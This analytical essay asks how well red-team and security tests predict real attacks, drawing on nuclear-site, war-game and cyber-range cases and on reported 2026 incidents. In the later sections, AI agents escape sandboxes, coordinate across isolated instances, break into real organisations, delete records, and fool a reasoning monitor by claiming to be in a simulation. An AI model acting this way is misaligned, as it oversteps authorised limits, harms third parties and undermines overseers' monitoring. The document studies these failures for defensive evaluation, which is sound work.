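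An AI company could avoid some of this by keeping the scenarios away from anyone who manages the defenders. It should also write down the result it expects before each test. The manager at Y-12 became suspicious only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. If a path analysis predicts that testers will usually get a decoy file out, and they never do, either the analysis is wrong or someone knew about the test in advance.

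### Refloating the fleet

The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game, changed the rules after the attack had begun. US Joint Forces Command ran the game in July and August 2002 to assess new ways of fighting. It involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined live and simulated forces. Paul Van Riper, a Marine general, commanded the opposing side, Red. He defeated the simulated US naval group in ten minutes, partly by launching attacks from commercial ships, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

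The controllers then had to decide which ships had sunk. In his declassified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper compares their count with the judgement of a retired naval officer who had 30 years' experience in surface warfare. The officer's list of losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, and none was a major warship or an amphibious ship. They based the number on how many ships the US side, called Blue, needed to carry on.

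Other restrictions helped Blue. Red could not begin significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue didn't have enough staff to play around the clock. The exercise director refused to let Red use chemical weapons, although they were an important part of its strategy. From 29 July he bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to Red's forces. Controllers had Red's air defences switch on their radars so that Blue could attack them, and planned to turn off any that survived. Blue couldn't muster enough force to take four islands, so controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. They also scripted the location of Red's commander, whom Blue couldn't find, for each day until his planned death on 9 August.

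Van Riper graded how much each restriction would affect the assessment. He thought biased news coverage in the game would have only a minor effect, the ban on night attacks a significant one, and the removal of a "thinking and adaptive" enemy a very significant one. Red-team reports could usefully do the same, because readers can't tell from a bare list which restrictions matter.

Van Riper was not neutral, and he describes his grades as subjective. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* notes that the command acknowledged in its own review limits on Red's freedom that ensured a Blue win. The official report nonetheless described the loss of an entire carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review.

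Refloating the ships was reasonable, because ending the game would have wasted live training scheduled for thousands of people. Red's first attack had already produced a useful result, and Blue's staff could still learn from the rest of the game. But Blue's later victory shouldn't be treated as evidence that its methods work against an enemy who can adapt. A weights exercise could go wrong in the same way if the controllers closed a route that testers had just found, let the exercise continue, and reported only that the team never got the decoy out. That report would omit the most important result, which is the route the testers found.

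### AI attackers in a simulated network

Tests of AI attackers start from scripted conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it measures how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts, The Decoder reports. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

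The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it before April 2026. Later that year, AISI introduced a harder range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
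| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three against six would still occur more than a third of the time. AISI's first published result for GPT-5.5 was two out of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The number of steps completed is a finer measure than the number of finished attacks. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

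The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who would end the attack, only 19 percent of the attacks that now succeed would get to the end. A model with a reason to stay quiet might trigger fewer alarms, though, so this calculation can't replace a test with real defenders. AISI says the results don't establish whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

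### The range that was supposed to last

Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median was 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

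Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that these models can complete the range. Even allowing for chance, they suggest a true success rate of at least about 78 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best in a later comparison on The Last Ones, failed every attempt on the newer range, so that range is clearly harder.

But AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models impersonate machines inside the network and reach its protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, the test unintentionally started from a position of assumed compromise. The 23 successes therefore show only what the models can do once they have a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

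Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have helped the models, whose goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The simulation also had no cloud identity services or real users.

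AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' capabilities, since a larger budget or human help might improve their performance, but the results don't set a minimum for their success against a defended company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The test could therefore overstate or understate how well the models would do against real companies. Nobody has measured these errors, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

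### Why anyone would script a test

The rules of a test can distort its result in many ways, but if both sides could do as they liked, nobody could compare one year's results with the next. The rise from 16 to 22 steps on The Last Ones is informative because both models faced the same network and the same limits.

One of those limits is the amount of text a model may process, measured in tokens. The exercise ends when the model reaches it. For a separate set of short cyber tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within this limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. Results under the limit clearly understate what the model can do. AISI keeps it because without it the best models succeed too often for the tasks to measure the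 length of work they can handle. On The Last Ones, the limit is 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point.

Scripts also limit the harm a test can do. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, a sensible precaution in a year when AI agents escaped from several test environments. A script can also isolate the effect of one control. If testers repeat the same attack with and without a new alarm, the difference in results shows what the alarm adds, whereas two teams choosing their own routes may never come near the alarm.

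The drawback of a fixed test is that it becomes less informative over time. AISI expected ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the best models, and drills can also become less informative as human defenders learn to recognise them.

### Dividing the budget for a weights exercise

Suppose a company wants to know whether new monitoring has raised its chance of catching a transfer of the decoy file from 50 to 80 percent. To have a good chance of detecting that improvement, it needs roughly 40 attempts before the change and 40 after. If each scripted transfer takes an hour, all 80 fit into two working weeks, whereas a single red team would need more than 18 years to run 80 unrestricted exercises of 12 weeks each.

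The scripted transfers would not test routes outside the script, such as a forgotten backup link. An unrestricted team might find such a route. The company could not use that single finding to measure a 30-point improvement, but it could not have found the route by running more drills.

A sensible programme therefore needs both scripted drills and open-ended tests. The company can run short drills throughout the year, varying the hour and the account so that staff don't learn to recognise them. Once a year or so, it can let a red team choose its own route and change its plans, without telling the defenders. When that team finds a new way out, the company should close it and add it to the drills, while leaving some old drills unchanged so that it can compare results over time.

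It should report the drill scores separately from the free team's results, because an average would hide the most useful comparison. If the drill scores improve every year but the free team keeps stealing the decoy, the defenders are getting better at the drills without making the weights much harder to steal.

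## What real attacks say about the tests

To find out whether red-team results predict the outcomes of real attacks, researchers would have to record, for each target, whether the testers got in, whether a real attacker later tried, and whether that attacker succeeded. If organisations that pass the test suffer as many thefts as those that fail, the test isn't measuring security.

### Why matched results are rare

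Checking test results against later thefts would take many more thefts than anyone is likely to see. Suppose 40 AI developers take the same test and half of them pass. In the next year, thieves steal the weights of one developer that passed and four that failed. Even if the test were worthless, five thefts would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about a third of the time. There are also far fewer than 40 developers of frontier models.

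Testing also changes the target. If a red team finds a path to the weights and the company closes it, nobody will learn whether a real thief would have used that path. If the weights are never stolen, the records don't show whether the repairs prevented a theft or the test was wrong to fail the company. Matched cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations that didn't fix what the testers found.

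The results of red-team tests and the details of real attacks also tend to be secret, which makes them hard to compare. More than 20 years after one famous US exercise, the head of its red team had only partly succeeded in getting its documents declassified, despite years of trying.

### Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise

That exercise was Eligible Receiver 97, which the US military ran in June 1997 without warning the defenders. About 30 specialists from the National Security Agency attacked the Department of Defense's networks, using laptops from local shops and software from the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*. They were allowed to attack only unclassified systems. They played the forces of North Korea, Iran and Cuba (Martelle 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). One of the team's leaders later said that the defenders were on the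 run by the third day, although the team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have used.

*Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a briefing by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reports that the military had little ability to detect or assess an attack and that its warning process was inadequate. Nobody coordinated the defence across the Department of Defense, and it was very hard to work out who was attacking.

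Less than eight months later, intruders began breaking into unclassified military computers through a well-known software flaw. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. They suspected Iraq because the US was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Gulf, and some of the attacks passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). After more than three weeks, investigators traced the attacks to two 16-year-olds in California, who had help from a teenager in Israel.

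The Joint Chiefs concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the exercise's findings. The military still had no effective warning system, too little ability to detect intrusions, and no good way to identify the attackers. The exercise had imitated hostile states and the real intruders were teenagers, but the difference hardly mattered because the testers and the teenagers both used simple, widely available methods. A test can therefore provide evidence about attackers it didn't imitate, at least if the weaknesses it finds are easy to exploit.

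The confirmation is weaker than it sounds, though, because the findings were broad and included no numbers, so almost any serious intrusion would have seemed to support them. Solar Sunrise is also poor evidence of how many intrusions went unnoticed, since the military did notice it. A later case, Moonlight Maze, is more useful on that point. By 1999, hackers apparently based in Russia had been copying military research from unclassified government computers for more than a year, and the FBI still couldn't identify them.

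Real attacks didn't confirm the most alarming part of the exercise, the attack on the power grid. Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze showed that outsiders could get into the unclassified networks, but not that they could go on to cause a blackout. The Los Angeles Times reported that the red team had penetrated computers controlling the electricity supply of major cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said that part was simulated, based on an assessment of real vulnerabilities, and their account is probably the better one because the military ran the exercise. An Energy Department official told the newspaper that shutting down parts of the grid would take a lot of work, and that a devastating surprise attack would require a lot of inside information.

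### Three protesters at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three peace protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant whose guards had seen their test scenarios in advance in 2003. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. The first guard to arrive said he didn't notice them until they walked up to his car and surrendered.

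The plant had excellent ratings at the time. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that official reports since at least 2010 had described its physical security as working as intended. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which was in charge of the plant, considered it one of their better sites. But the NNSA based its ratings on quarterly reports from its local office, which relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The apparent agreement between several assessors therefore largely reflected the contractors' own opinion.

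One assessment did hold up, in a narrow sense. In May 2012 a Department of Energy office examined the alarm system and found a high probability that it would detect intruders. Two months later the alarms did go off, but the guards' response failed:

- One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Another had the protesters on his camera screen and didn't notice them.
- Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

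In the path analysis that Byrum and colleagues describe, the overall probability of detection also depends on whether a person judges the alarm correctly. If sensors catch 95 percent of intruders but guards believe only one alarm in five, the overall probability is 19 percent.

The guards had some reason to doubt the alarms. At the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013) hearing, a congressman said the system produced hundreds of false alarms a day. At 200 a day, there would be 73,000 false alarms a year and perhaps one real intrusion in several years, so a guard who assumed each alarm was false would almost always be right. An announced exercise is unlikely to reveal this problem because it puts guards on alert.

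Routine equipment tests missed other weaknesses. Staff checked only whether each device was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked. One broken feature would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working. A stationary camera covering the place where they got in had been broken for about six months. Managers received a list of broken equipment every day, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures.

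After the protesters had shown that the plant's physical security was inadequate, the NNSA rated it "unsatisfactory" for that fiscal year, Oak Ridge Today (2013) reported.

Y-12 is mainly evidence against self-assessment, since the favourable ratings didn't come from a red team. A case at another nuclear site suggests that independent testing would have done better. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the chairman recalled that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had given its own physical security a passing mark in 2008, and that the federal managers on site had agreed. When an independent office tested the laboratory, it gave the lowest possible rating to the guards' performance and the physical protection of classified materials. No real attack followed, so the case can't show whether the independent test was accurate, but it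 does show that the two methods can give opposite results for the same site.

Broader reviews in 1999, 2002 and 2005 had also criticised the Department of Energy's management of security. Donald Alston, a retired general who helped review the break-in, counted 111 recommendations in the 2005 study. The department had graded how well it carried them out without anyone testing the repairs, and Alston disagreed with several of the grades.

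### What silence says about stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no known confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since. This is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a theft and announced it.

The US military measured how often people notice intrusions in the 1990s. From 1992, its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) attacked the department's own computers over the internet and recorded what happened. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), testimony by the congressional audit office, reports that DISA got in 65 percent of the time. The fuller report that GAO published the same day follows the attacks from start to finish:

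| Stage | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| DISA attacked | 38,000 |
| DISA got in | About 24,700 |
| The target noticed | 988 |
| The target reported it to DISA | 267 |

The targets noticed 4 percent of the successful attacks and reported about 1 percent. (GAO gives the share that drew a response as 1 in 150, but its own counts work out to about 1 in 90.)

DISA used its tests to estimate how many real attacks had gone unreported. Military sites officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, but DISA thought there might have been as many as 250,000. Applying the reporting rate from the tests gives only about 80,000, so DISA must also have made other assumptions. By either estimate, sites officially reported less than 1 percent of attacks.

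If each theft of weights had a 4 percent chance of becoming known, there would be an 82 percent chance that five thefts all stayed hidden. Raising the chance of discovery to 50 percent would reduce that to 3 percent. The true figure is probably well above 4 percent for a leading AI developer today, because monitoring has improved since the 1990s and a terabyte of outgoing data is easier to notice than a break-in. But a compressed copy is smaller and so harder to notice, and a company that notices a theft may choose not to disclose it.

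A company that has detected no theft of its weights can use red-team exercises to estimate how likely it is that it missed one. Suppose that, before considering the lack of detections, it put the chance of a theft in the last year at 20 percent. If its defenders catch 90 percent of the red teams that reach the weights, that chance falls to about 2 percent, but if they catch 4 percent, it falls only to about 19 percent.

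The lack of known thefts is also mostly evidence about older models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company decided in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company then cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The absence of known thefts in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the security of a more valuable model on a network that has since changed.

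### Models that attacked real organisations

In 2026, AI companies got unplanned evidence of how well their test boundaries worked. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

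OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had also attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic has since published a longer assessment that adds a fourth case to the three it disclosed in July.

| Claude model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
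| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |

A partner company had built all of these tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the partner had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had also overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners, in the company-wide security effort that began in April.

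In OpenAI's case, according to Anthropic, the models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Trying to open an outside web page before each test would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem, but it would not have exposed OpenAI's. To find an unknown flaw, a person or model has to try to escape. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test attack the sandbox before the real evaluation starts, under close supervision and without internet access.

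The incidents also show that a lack of known attacks doesn't mean there were none. The Opus 4.6 attack took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though it had a full transcript. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed this case because Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search had therefore found three of the four known cases, and a company looking for a thief who deletes the logs will probably do worse.

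### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic tests whether its models behave as intended before releasing them, but it says these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, including reckless actions and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the targets were real.

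Anthropic has built a test based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show how often they would attack if the surroundings were real.

The company also checked whether its current defences would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three. An automatic monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Such checks are worth doing, but this one covered only three incidents, and it has the same limit as testing against a fixed list of jailbreaks.

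Anthropic's first account of the incidents was too generous. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. METR is to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff, so the account may change again.

### Were these attackers too unusual to count?

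One objection is that ordinary users would not encounter these models. The companies had switched off the safeguards that block hacking and told the models to attack something. Anthropic also told its models that nothing was real, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

The objection is right that the incidents can't show how often released products would do such things, but it is much weaker when applied to the boundaries. Developers need a sandbox because they test models with the safeguards off, and the sandbox is supposed to hold no matter what the model tries. A thief with stolen weights could also run the model without the developer's classifiers, so an unprotected model is the right one to consider when judging how much harm a theft could do.

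However, Anthropic's four cases all came from one partner's tests, and in each case the partner had left the internet connection open, so they shouldn't count as four independent failures. They are strong evidence that this arrangement was unsafe, but weak evidence about how often test environments fail in general.

The attacks also don't show how well a typical company would withstand such a model. The victims weren't a random sample, and no one has published red-team results for those organisations to compare with the attacks. The attacks do show that models can break into some real organisations, whose networks weren't built as test targets. Tests on simulated networks had left that in doubt.

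The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, again without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic says the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. The testers had relied on the model to stay within its task, and it went beyond that task without breaking through any technical barrier.

### Recorded misuse of models

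Safeguards on a running model should be easier to check against real attacks than protections for the weights, because the developer can see both the red team's attempts and customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are the most notable cases it found, so they can't be used to calculate a rate to compare with red teams' attack success rates. But they show whether testers are imitating the right kind of attack.

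Many tests of safeguards send a model one harmful request and judge the answer, but the attackers in Anthropic's report mostly ran long operations in which AI agents did one task after another. A group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software, and rewrote the software until the products no longer did. In another case, criminals stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

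A model could refuse every openly harmful request in a test and still help with much of a real attack, because tasks such as sorting files or setting up a web server look harmless by themselves. Testers would have to give the model a whole operation, split into ordinary-looking tasks, and measure how far it got before a safeguard stopped it.

The cases also cast doubt on how much closing accounts protects a developer. One attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the attacker's own account would not have stopped this, and the traffic would have appeared to come from a paying customer.

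Anthropic found no hacking operations that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against such use. The only misuse case involving these models was an attempt at distillation. The absence of hacking cases is consistent with the safeguards working as well as they do in tests. But Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, which describes its testing, only in June 2026, so criminals had less than three of the nine months to use the model. They may also have hidden their activity better, or found the older models good enough.

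Recorded distillation campaigns allow a rough comparison of test results with actual use. In OpenAI's test of its new safeguards, success rates fell by factors of 270 and about 25, similar to the 10- to 100-fold drop that Anthropic reported among real distillers. The similarity is mildly encouraging, but the figures come from different companies, and OpenAI counted successful attempts while Anthropic counted tokens.

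Figures from actual use also miss any campaign that goes unnoticed, and the one that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot AI was spread over thousands of users. A developer could estimate how much it misses by running a small imitation campaign from accounts its monitoring staff don't know about and counting how many of those accounts they find. Before introducing a safeguard, it could also record how far it expects real extraction to fall, then later publish that prediction with the result.
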